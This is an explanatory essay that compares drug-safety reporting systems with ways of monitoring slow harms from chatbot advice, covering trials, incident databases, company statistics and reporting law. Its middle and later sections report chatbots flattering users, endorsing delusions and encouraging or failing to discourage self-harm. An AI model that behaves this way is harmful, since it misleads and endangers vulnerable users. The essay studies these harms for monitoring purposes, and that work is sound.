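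In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They spent just as much time with other people. Participants were assigned a chatbot at random, so reverse causation cannot explain the difference. But the difference is small, and a comparison between two chatbots does not show whether flattery made people less satisfied or neutral advice made them more so. Users of the sycophantic version were also almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. That effect appeared early and then persisted, whereas an effect that built up like bromide would have kept growing for a while. Only the feeling of being understood by the chatbot rose during the three weeks, and it rose with the neutral version too, though more slowly.

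In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. The model remembered earlier conversations for one group, had the results of a survey about the user for another, and had neither for a third. The researchers report that users' feelings of closeness to the AI, and their views of its competence and usefulness, changed more with repeated exposure than with personalisation. But they randomised only personalisation, since everyone had the same number of conversations. Some of the changes might have come from users getting used to the questionnaires over the five days.

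Claims of benefit need the same scrutiny. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) describes people who used Ash, a mental-health chatbot, for four weeks. Their sleep and life satisfaction improved, and they did not become more isolated. There was no comparison group, and the researchers call the product "our AI". People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many of them would have felt better a month later anyway, so reverse causation makes the product look better here.

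Randomised trials avoid most of these problems but have some of their own. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-term Measurements* that participants know researchers are logging their conversations, and may confide less or behave differently. Participants also talk on a schedule, while someone in trouble may talk for six hours in one night. All these trials of personal conversation lasted four weeks or less. A trial of that length could have detected bromism but would have missed the harm from phenacetin.

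### Lost skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises the study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen during a colonoscopy. The study covered only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after.

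Before the software arrived, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found them in about 39 more patients. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Reverse causation is also unlikely, because the centres brought in the software before the fall. Selection is a more serious problem. If doctors tended to use the software on patients who seemed likely to have growths, the patients left for unassisted procedures would have had fewer to find. The season or the overall mix of patients may have changed too. The review treats the result as an early signal, which seems right. The result also concerns software that points things out in images, so it is weak evidence about someone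 who asks a chatbot how to answer a difficult email.

Trials of AI tutoring test skill more directly, provided that students take the exam without AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and students with the tools did better in supervised, in-person exams. The tools made no difference to how active students were in the course or how satisfied they were with it.

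*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the education company Eedi, randomised 165 secondary-school pupils in Britain. Those helped by an AI tutor went on to solve 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone. A human tutor checked every message from the AI before the pupil saw it.

Teachers or tutors controlled the AI in both trials, so the results may not apply to a student who takes answers from a general-purpose chatbot and skips the practice. But the trials do show that regular AI use doesn't necessarily make people worse at working without it.

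### One bias shared by many users

Suppose a million people ask whether to rent or buy a home, and the advice sways 5% of them. If they ask thousands of human advisers with different leanings, roughly as many will be swayed towards renting as towards buying. If they all ask one chatbot that slightly favours buying, 50,000 people will be swayed towards buying. Each may have asked only once, so this need not be a slow harm in the strict sense. The influence would be hard to detect for the reason Rose gave, that few people would be free of it.

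Experiments on political opinion indicate how large the influence can be. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* measured how far people agreed with statements about British politics before and after a conversation with a model instructed to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points, or 41%, more than a written message from an AI did. These figures imply that a conversation moved opinions by about 10 points, of which roughly 4 would have remained a month later.

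An ordinary chatbot with a slight leaning would probably have much less effect, because nobody has told it to persuade. The experiment does not show whether many small nudges over months of use would add up to a comparable effect. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to chatbots with different leanings and follow them for months.

Even a one-point shift in opinion could matter if everyone moved in the same direction, as they might if they all used a model with the same leaning. If the vote also shifted by one point, that would reverse a referendum result of 50.4% to 49.6%, and no individual voter would have noticed a change.

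## Adverse-event reporting for medicines and what it misses

Governments have collected reports of harm from medicines since the 1960s, and a reporting scheme for AI advice would probably borrow from these schemes. They began after thalidomide, a sedative launched by a West German company in 1957, which doctors in many countries also gave to pregnant women for nausea. The drug injured about 10,000 children. In late 1961, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney separately linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs.

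Thalidomide also caused slow harm. In December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* printed a letter from Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor, about patients with numb, tingling feet and hands who had taken the drug for 18 months or more. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the FDA, saw the letter and asked for more evidence about nerve damage. She was still not satisfied when news of the birth defects arrived, so the drug never went on general sale in the United States. Florence's warning had this effect only because a journal printed it and Kelsey happened to read it.

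### How a report travels

Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 to give early warning of possible hazards, according to the MHRA's *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*. The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, now runs the scheme. The scheme's original committee also sent warnings back to doctors. In *Happy 50th birthday, Yellow Cards*, Aronson (2014) recalls that the first handout in his pharmacology course was one of the committee's leaflets, about an antibiotic that could destroy white blood cells.

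A Yellow Card is a spontaneous report, meaning that somebody chooses to send it. A nurse who suspects that a tablet caused a patient's heart attack enters the drug, the reaction, a few details about the patient and her own contact details. She doesn't have to prove anything. The MHRA gives the reaction a standard code, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are counted together, and its staff look for patterns. The MHRA also shares the report with a centre in Uppsala, Sweden, that maintains the World Health Organization's database. Ten countries began pooling reports in 1968, and the database now holds tens of millions. A reaction with one case in each of six countries may be noticeable only in the pooled reports.

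At first only doctors could send a Yellow Card. *Testing Treatments*, a guide to medical research for the public, dates patient reporting to 2005 and puts the yearly total at more than 20,000 reports. *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* had recommended patient reporting because patients may notice effects that nobody else reports. This seems right for slow harms, since a person who has felt a little worse each month for three years knows more about the change than a doctor who sees them twice a year.

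American doctors and patients can report directly to the FDA, but most reports reach it through manufacturers, which must by law pass them on. In March 2026 the agency began to merge its separate databases into one. According to an FDA notice, medicines, cosmetics and vaccines are in the first group to move, followed by medical devices, foods and dietary supplements.

### The proportional reporting ratio

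A regulator with 20 reports of liver failure on a drug does not know how many people took it or how many other cases went unreported, so it cannot calculate a risk. But it can compare the mix of illnesses in this drug's reports with the mix for all other drugs. According to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*, the usual measure in Britain is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which uses four counts.

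| | Reports of the illness | Reports of anything else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of a product's reports that concern the illness by the same share for all other products. *Signal mining of botulinum toxin type A adverse events* gives the common threshold for a signal as at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far a count departs from the expected count, and chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than one time in 20.

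Here is the calculation for two invented products, in a database of a million reports.

| | Liver failure | Heart attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product's reports | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| All other reports | 2,000 of 999,000 (0.2%) | 50,000 of 999,000 (5%) |
| PRR | 10 | 1.2 |
| Chi-squared | 160 | 2.1 |

If neither product did any harm, we would expect about 2 reports of liver failure for the first and 50 of heart attacks for the second. The first product has 18 more than expected and stands out. The second has 10 more, which is well below the threshold, because a PRR of 2 would require about 100 reports of heart attacks, twice the number expected. Collecting more reports would not help, because 6,000 reports of heart attacks out of 100,000 gives the same ratio.

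Some regulators use a looser rule. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, a study of the European Union's database, required at least three cases and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR that was entirely above 1. With 600 heart attacks in 10,000 reports, the interval would run from about 1.1 to 1.3, and the second product would count as a signal. But many harmless products would also count, since a ratio of 1.2 can arise just because a drug's users are older than other patients. The researchers tried comparing each drug only with others for the same kind of illness, which should remove some of these false signals.

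The heart attack example is also generous to the method, because it assumes that doctors report the extra heart attacks.

### Missing reports and floods of reports

In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared the drug reactions found by close monitoring with those that were reported. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises their results. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%. Even dramatic illnesses go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin comes away in sheets. Only 4% of the 674 cases had reached the national reporting scheme.

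Doctors leave out some kinds of reaction more than others, which can distort the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). If they left out 94% of every kind, the missing share would cancel out and the PRR would not change. The 94% figure covers only reactions that the monitoring had detected. When nobody suspects the product, as is common with slow harms, none of the reactions are reported.

A Finnish survey shows the difference between failing to report a suspected reaction and never suspecting one. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 38% of 132 health professionals admitted that they had not always reported reactions they suspected. Of the 55 who had never sent a report, 43 said they would have reported any reaction they suspected, which implies that they had never suspected one. A quicker form would not produce more reports from those 43. The Swedish doctor Mikael Hoffmann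 argues, in Drug Safety Matters' *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, that reporting drives fail because doctors care most about the patient in front of them, whom a report doesn't help. Hoffmann would rather make it easier to record reactions in the patient's notes, where the next doctor will see them.

Publicity has the opposite effect. In 2007 the maker of New Zealand's standard thyroid tablet changed its inactive ingredients. The national reporting centre had received 14 reports about the tablet in the previous 30 years. It received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months, while newspapers and television covered patients' complaints. The hormone was the same, and laboratory tests found the correct amount in the new tablets. A few patients may have absorbed them differently, but most of the increase probably came from the coverage.

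Paying doctors for reports could also distort the figures. Alvarado (2026), in *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*, describes an American plan, led by the vaccine sceptic Robert F. Kennedy Jr., to reimburse doctors who report suspected side effects of vaccines. The plan may well bring in genuine cases that doctors would otherwise not report. But a rise in reports after the payments begin will not be evidence that vaccines have become more dangerous.

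### Products bought without a prescription

Medical records usually don't show that someone bought a headache powder with cash, because no doctor prescribes it and no insurer pays for it. Even France's national health records, among the most complete in the world, omit medicines that the state does not reimburse, so they would not have included bromide sedatives.

Supermarkets do record purchases through loyalty cards. In 2023 a team led by James Flanagan at Imperial College London compared the purchases of 153 women with ovarian cancer and 120 women without it. The women with cancer bought more painkillers and indigestion remedies from about eight months before their diagnosis. The likely explanation is reverse causation, in which undiagnosed tumours caused pain and bloating that the women treated with these products. Purchase records can therefore fill the gap in exposure data, but they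 don't rule out reverse causation.

### Searching health records

In active surveillance, investigators look up what happened to everyone in a defined group of users instead of waiting for reports. They usually do this by linking prescriptions to hospital records. They therefore know how many people used the medicine, which spontaneous reports do not show.

Congress told the FDA in 2007 to build a system for studying drug safety in insurance and medical records, and the agency launched Sentinel in full in 2016 after a long pilot. Insurers and health systems keep the patient records themselves. When the FDA has a question, each runs the same program on its data and returns only summary figures.

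An early test concerned dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010. Doctors reported serious bleeding far more often for dabigatran than for warfarin, the older drug. But they had known for half a century that warfarin causes bleeding and seldom reported it. In the Sentinel pilot, new users of warfarin bled 1.8 to 2.6 times as often as new users of dabigatran, but this comparison did not adjust for differences between the patients. The FDA later made that adjustment in a study of older Americans. Dabigatran caused fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain than warfarin but more bleeding in the gut, so the danger was smaller than the reports had suggested and greater than the pilot had suggested.

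Sentinel suits harms that appear quickly, such as bleeding. But Americans often change insurer when they change jobs, and the old insurer's records then stop. If someone takes a drug for ten years under four insurers, no single insurer's records cover the whole period.

Regulators also want to check a new drug every few months instead of waiting for a final analysis. If each of ten checks on the growing data has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless drug has about a 19% chance of setting off at least one. Sequential testing reduces this risk by using a stricter threshold. If investigators accept only results that chance would produce about 1% of the time, the overall risk over ten checks returns to 5%. However, more people must then be injured before investigators can detect a real harm.

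### Registries and blood surveys

Women taking a medicine join a pregnancy registry before anyone knows how the pregnancy will end, so a bad outcome cannot affect who joins. In one North American registry for epilepsy drugs, 16 of 149 women who took valproate (10.7%) had a baby with a major malformation, compared with 2.9% of women on other epilepsy drugs. Such a registry misses harms that appear after follow-up ends. Valproate also lowers children's intelligence, which nobody can measure in a newborn, and a registry like this would have missed the cancers that DES caused in the teenage daughters of women who took it while pregnant.

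A disease registry starts with the illness and lists everyone who has it. Investigators can link that list to prescription records to see what those people had taken, but only as far back as the records go. Sweden's national register of prescriptions dates from 2005, so for a tumour diagnosed in 2007 it covers at most about two and a half years before the diagnosis.

Blood surveys measure exposure in people who may not know they have been exposed. Levin's proposal to test every patient with an acute psychosis for bromide was based on the same idea. The United States tests blood from a sample of its whole population, and this survey found that average lead levels fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980 as refiners used less lead in petrol. But such a survey detects only the chemicals it tests for, and it gives little information about a drug that leaves the body within a day.

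### Medroxyprogesterone and meningioma

Medroxyprogesterone acetate is a synthetic hormone that women receive as a contraceptive injection every three months, often as Depo-Provera. About 74 million women worldwide were using injectable contraception in 2019. A meningioma is a slow-growing and usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain, but it can press on the brain and require surgery. In the United States it affects about 9.5 in every 100,000 people each year.

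A related hormone, cyproterone acetate, was suspected first. *Medroxyprogesterone acetate and meningioma* traces the suspicion to two case reports in 2007, which a French national study confirmed in 2019. Women who had taken more than 60 grams, about five years' treatment, had 20 times the usual risk of meningioma. A 2012 study of hormone treatment for the menopause had found no increase, but it put all hormones of this family, the progestogens, in one group. Grouping can easily hide a harm. If women use ten hormones equally and one of them multiplies the risk by five, the average risk for the group is only 1.4 times normal.

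In *Use of progestogens and the risk of intracranial meningioma* (2024), Roland, Neumann and colleagues therefore examined the hormones one by one. They used French records of reimbursed medicines, which cover more than 99% of the population, linked to hospital records. They found 18,061 women who had surgery for a meningioma between 2009 and 2018, and matched each with five women of the same age from the same area. Then they checked which of the women had received each hormone in the year before the surgery.

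Only 20 of these 108,366 women had received the injection, 9 of the surgery patients and 11 of the others. If the injection made no difference, about a sixth of the 20, or three or four women, should have been surgery patients. Chance would produce nine or more about once in 350 such studies. After the researchers separated out women who had taken three hormones already known to be risky, the odds ratio was 5.55 (95% confidence interval 2.27 to 13.56). For a rare illness, an odds ratio is roughly how many times the risk multiplies.

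Roland and colleagues also tested their method on exposures whose effects were already known. Cyproterone gave a high odds ratio, 19.21, as expected. The copper coil, which contains no hormone and should have given 1, gave 1.13 (1.01 to 1.25). A ratio of 1.1 or 1.2 from these records is therefore little evidence of a real effect, but the same bias could not explain a ratio of 5.55.

The main weakness was the small numbers, because the injection is rarely used in France. Larger studies elsewhere found a higher risk, but their estimates of the increase differ. The table draws on *Progestogen use and the risk of intracranial meningioma* (Hudelist, Roux and colleagues, 2026) and on a Danish study described in Pharmacy Times' *Study Links Several Progestogen Contraceptives to Rare Meningioma Risk* (2026).

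| Records | Relative risk or odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France, national | 5.55 | 2.27 to 13.56 |
| Sweden, national | 5.49 | 4.51 to 6.67 |
| Denmark, national | 4.55 | 2.19 to 9.45 |
| United States, health-record network | 2.43 | 1.77 to 3.33 |
| United States, one Alabama hospital | 1.9 | 0.99 to 4.5 |
| United States, Alabama Medicaid | 1.81 | 1.14 to 2.89 |
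| United States, private insurance | 1.68 | 1.50 to 1.87 |

Hudelist and colleagues pooled all of these except the Danish study and got 2.68, but the studies differ too much for the average to be very informative. All the American figures are lower than the European ones. This may be partly because American records are incomplete, so a woman whose injections predate her current insurer counts as a non-user. The studies also defined use differently. In the private insurance records, women with more than three years of injections had an odds ratio of 2.50, so this looks like a slow harm. The Danish researchers found that the extra risk had generally disappeared five years after women stopped.

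Spontaneous reports also contained the signal. Woods (2025), in *Meningioma in Users of Medroxyprogesterone and Other Progestogen Contraceptives*, searched eight years of American reports about women, up to March 2024. Meningioma appeared in 22 of the 9,438 reports that mentioned medroxyprogesterone and in 1,362 of about 4.55 million others, which gives a PRR of 7.8, far above the threshold. The French study appeared only in the last days of this period, so its publicity cannot explain much of the ratio. The method works well in cases like this, where the tumour is rare and the increase in risk is large. But compared with those 22 reports, the private insurance records alone included 480 users with a meningioma, and at an odds ratio of 1.68 the injection would account for about 190 of them. An individual doctor had little chance of noticing the link, since UCSF Brain Tumor Center's *Meningiomas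 are associated with some birth control* puts the risk at about five in 10,000 users.

#### What regulators did

Europe acted about five months after the French study came out. In *PRAC recommendations on signals* (2024), the European Medicines Agency's safety committee required all injections and high-dose tablets of the drug to carry a new warning that women who have or have had a meningioma must not use them, except to treat cancer. The new text cites the French study's counts of 9 and 11 women. The committee included tablets as a precaution, because the study had looked only at the injection.

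The United States took 15 months longer. According to Black Belt News Network's *FDA Adds Brain Tumor Warning to Depo-Provera Birth Control Shot*, Pfizer, the manufacturer, said it learned of a possible link in 2023 and asked to add a warning in early 2024. The FDA refused, saying the studies did not clearly support a warning for every product containing the drug. This was a reasonable objection to a warning on low-dose tablets, but a much weaker one to a warning on the injection. Pfizer sent a revised request in June 2025, and the FDA approved it on 12 December, according to Epocrates' *FDA adds brain tumor warning to Depo‑Provera label* (2025). The FDA had first approved the injection as a contraceptive 33 years earlier. By the time it approved the warning, more than 1,000 women were suing Pfizer, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA adds brain tumor warning to Depo-Provera label*.

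The warning is based on observational studies (The Medical Letter, *New Warning for Injectable Medroxyprogesterone*, 2026). A randomised trial is hardly possible, because it would need roughly 60,000 women in each group if the risk is five in 10,000 among users and two in 10,000 among other women.

France had already gone further with cyproterone. From 2018 its authorities recommended regular brain scans, and in 2019 the national insurer used its payment records to write to patients and to send each prescriber a list of those affected. Patients and doctors then had to sign a yearly form about the risk. Hudelist and colleagues report that the number of users fell from 55,000 to 7,900 by the end of 2021, and that the yearly rate of meningioma operations linked to the drug fell by about 93%. A reporting scheme could not have contacted all these patients, because it has no record of users who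 haven't been reported to it. For the contraceptive injection, scanning everyone would be poor value, because at five cases in 10,000, doctors would scan about 2,000 users to find one tumour.

### What the systems cost, and a French failure

These systems cost little compared with what a country spends on medicines. The ASCO Post's *FDA consolidates systems into one cohesive adverse event monitoring tool* puts the cost of the FDA's seven old report databases at about $37 million a year, and the agency expects merging them to save $120 million over five years. In 2014 the FDA gave the institute that leads Sentinel a five-year contract worth up to $150 million, or about $30 million a year. French investigators can use records that the insurer already keeps to pay bills.

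Those same insurance records did not protect French patients from benfluorex, a diabetes drug that many people took to lose weight. It went on sale in 1976 and was a chemical relative of fenfluramine, a slimming drug that left the market in 1997 because it damaged heart valves. French doctors reported a first case of valve damage from benfluorex in 1999, but no action followed. From 2007 Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, collected more cases from her own hospital. The insurer's epidemiologists did not search the records until 2009. Within a few weeks they found that, among a million people with diabetes, users of the drug went into hospital with leaking heart valves about three times as often as non-users. Benfluorex left the market that November.

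## Monitoring AI advice for slow harms

The French insurer held the evidence against benfluorex for years before anyone searched for it. Chatbot companies may also be holding evidence of harm that no one has looked for. They can record every message, its date and the model that replied, which is a better record of exposure than any doctor had for bromide. But they rarely know what happened to the user afterwards. Doctors, relatives and journalists see people who have come to harm, but they don't know how many others used the same chatbot without trouble. Most monitoring in December 2026 uses either records of chatbot use or reports of harm, but not both.

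### Counting incidents in the news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are public collections of news reports about harm from AI. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched both collections for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 in the OECD collection.

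Most of the 77 were duplicates or general stories about how chatbots respond to people in distress. Removing these left one separate case in 2024 and three in 2025. The other database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the researchers' software estimated that the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of that estimate came from two entries, one of them about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

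Even a clean count would not be a rate, because the number of entries can rise when more people use chatbots, when each conversation becomes more dangerous, or when journalists become more interested. To separate the first two, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many relevant conversations took place. They started from ChatGPT's weekly users, scaled the number up to include other chatbots, and kept the roughly 18% who were American. They assumed that 0.15% of these users talked about suicide or self-harm in any week, and used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot replied badly.

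| United States | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching entries in the OECD database | 8 | 77 |
| Separate cases among them | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, the number of bad replies rose by two thirds while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. The fall in risk is plausible, because newer models did better in OpenAI's tests. The totals are probably much too high, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for those tests and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The researchers also applied the 0.15% figure, which dates from October 2025, to both years, so the estimated growth in conversations only reflects growth in users.

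News databases are a poor way to find slow harms. Newspapers may report a suicide, but they will not report that a man gradually stopped seeing his friends over two years. Year-on-year comparisons also hide a problem that appears in April and disappears by June. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and say that surveys and data from the companies are needed for harms too private or diffuse to appear in incident reports. Their method also requires an analyst to name the harm before counting it.

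### Reports from users and their families

The nearest thing to a collection of spontaneous reports comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports that the project collected through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90.

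A pair of raters with clinical experience read each report, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that 102 reports (55%) described delusions and that the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in 50 of these. More than half of all reports mentioned isolation, a third mentioned a broken relationship, a sixth mentioned a lost job, and four reports described a death by suicide.

The raters gave the same answer about delusions in 70.8% of reports. Some of that agreement would have occurred by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

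kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For delusions, kappa was 0.52, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 39% agreement. The raters achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. This moderate result is understandable, since a few paragraphs from a worried sister may not show how firmly someone held a belief. For harm to others, the raters agreed on 93.5% of reports, but kappa was only 0.27. Such harm was rare, and two raters who almost always answer "no" will agree on most reports by chance.

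#### The cluster in mid-2025

Only 86 reports gave a date for the start of the harm, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which it soon rolled back, and let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Morrin and colleagues mention both changes but note that the cluster of dates may only reflect growing use.

The form could have produced some of the cluster, because people are more likely to report recent problems than old ones. The form opened on 7 August 2025, and symptoms had lasted a median of four months, so a typical person who reported in the first few weeks would have fallen ill that spring, even if the true rate had been steady for years.

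Onset dates among users of other companies' chatbots would help to distinguish between these explanations. If the GPT-4o update caused the cluster, it should appear only among ChatGPT users, whereas the timing of the form would affect users of every chatbot. But 126 of the 185 reports concerned ChatGPT, and other chatbots were mentioned only 38 times in total, too few for a useful comparison.

In the 64 reports that gave a figure, users had been talking to the chatbot for a median of 12 months. Morrin and colleagues think this suggests that risk may emerge over sustained use. The median is weak evidence for a slow harm, because ChatGPT had been available for almost three years and many unharmed users would also have been using it for a year.

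Relatives reported isolation 54 percentage points more often than users did, and loss of insight 38 points more often. The cases relatives reported may have been more severe, but people who are losing touch with reality are also less able to report it. A scheme that accepted reports only from users would miss many of these people.

Morrin and colleagues rightly describe their findings as preliminary signal detection. The reports are a good reason to investigate, but they come from people who were looking for somewhere to report harm, so they cannot show how common such harm is or whether the chatbot caused it. Two of the researchers have received OpenAI funding for other work, and another runs the support group.

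Hospitals can avoid some of this self-selection. Dolan (2026) reports in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* that 61% of the cases found at one large medical centre were in people having their first episode of psychosis. That could mean such people are especially vulnerable. To find out, researchers would need to know what share of the centre's other patients with psychosis were having a first episode, and how many of those patients used chatbots as heavily.

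### What the companies publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates from a developer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports later estimates from an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
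| OpenAI | Weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Conversations in which such distortion seems to have happened | 0.048% |

*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) converts the first two percentages into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million users. The paper points out that nobody outside OpenAI has validated the figures.

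OpenAI warns that detecting such rare conversations means accepting some false positives, and even a small error rate can matter a great deal. Suppose that 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds nine in ten of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of everyone else. It will flag 0.068% of users, close to OpenAI's published figure, and almost three quarters of those flagged will be well. The true error rate could be much lower or higher than in this example.

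The weekly figures also don't show how many different people are involved over a longer period. If 0.15% of 800 million users show heightened attachment each week, they could be the same 1.2 million people all year, which would suggest a lasting problem in a small group. If they were different people every week, the yearly total would be about 62 million, which would suggest a passing state that many people go through.

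A more useful figure would be the share of users who show signs of attachment, measured in their first month, sixth month and second year. OpenAI could calculate this from its own records. The share could rise even if use did not cause attachment, because people who feel attached are more likely to stay. To allow for this, OpenAI would have to follow everyone who joined in a given month, including those who left.

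The Claude figures have the same gap, because they count conversations instead of people. *Who's in Charge?* also notes that users who regret acting on a chatbot's advice may never come back to say so, and if they don't, the log has no record of the harm.

Later publications from OpenAI have not filled these gaps. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new estimates of how many show signs of crisis or attachment. OpenAI had already warned that future measurements might not be comparable with the first ones. OpenAI says its Signals project will publish quarterly statistics on how people use ChatGPT and let researchers download some of the data. These statistics could supply a denominator for outside studies, but they would not show what happened to the users.

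OpenAI published its first report on teenagers in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) ("OpenAI's first teen report"), which relays a Reuters story, teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but it is weak evidence about slow harms, which would be expected mainly among the heaviest users.

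Outsiders can check some of a company's safeguards by posing as users. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert reached the parent. OpenAI replied that the alerts can take hours to activate after the accounts are linked. Such a test can show that an alert fails to arrive, but alerts about dangerous conversations are not designed to detect gradual change.

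### What the law requires

The main reporting laws concern serious events, and most of them apply to few companies. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it requires | Does it cover gradual harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force since August 2025 | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents | Only once someone links a serious injury to the model |
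| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Planned for August 2026, with a delay proposed | Reports of serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems | Only once someone links a serious injury to the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Planned for August 2026, with a delay proposed | Makers of "high-risk" systems monitor them in use | Possibly, but it sets no method |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No |
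| New York, RAISE Act | Starts in 2027 | Much the same as California | No |

The start date of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules is uncertain. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of these duties, in many cases until December 2027. The date matters little for everyday advice, because the Act's high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring and would not normally include a general-purpose chatbot that helps someone decide whether to leave a job.

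Article 55 is therefore the European reporting rule most relevant to AI advice. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death and serious harm to health, even if the AI caused them only indirectly. In principle that could include an illness that developed over two years of use. But a company cannot report an incident until somebody suspects a connection, and with a slow harm nobody has yet noticed one. Mengesha and colleagues add that the European reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

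The Act's monitoring duties come closer to what is needed to detect slow harms, because companies have to collect data even when no incident has occurred. A voluntary European code of practice sets the same expectation for makers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither text specifies how to analyse the data. A company could meet the requirement with a yearly count of complaints or with a study that follows new users for three years, but only the study would have much chance of finding a slow harm.

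California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Ten thousand separate injuries, each developing over a year, would not qualify. The state's companion-chatbot law comes closer to addressing ordinary harm. As passed in 2025, it requires operators, from July 2027, to report how often they have referred users to crisis services. This is also a count of events, and it could rise either because users are worse off or because the chatbot has become better at recognising distress.

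As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents. Medicines law is much broader because it covers suspected reactions even if no one has established the cause.

### A Yellow Card for chatbots

Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that regulators such as the MHRA could log mental-health harms linked to AI, as they do side effects of medicines. They discuss this as one benefit of treating "AI psychosis" as a distinct condition, since a shared definition would help doctors to recognise and count cases. They also caution that existing diagnoses may already be adequate, that the name implies AI causes psychosis, which nobody has proved, and that a label about psychosis could draw attention away from other harms.

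A Yellow Card scheme for chatbots could work without a new diagnosis. Each report could record the product, the approximate date of first use, hours of use a day, whether memory was on, and what changed in the person's life. The scheme should accept reports from relatives. The model's version would matter too, but few users know it, so the company would have to supply it from the user's account.

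Such a scheme would work best for a signature illness. The most common delusional theme in the 102 reports was that the AI is conscious, which raters found in 47 of them. But Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10 to 20% of American adults said that AI systems are already conscious, so the belief is too common to identify a case unless the report also describes something like lost sleep, a lost job or a conviction that no argument can shake.

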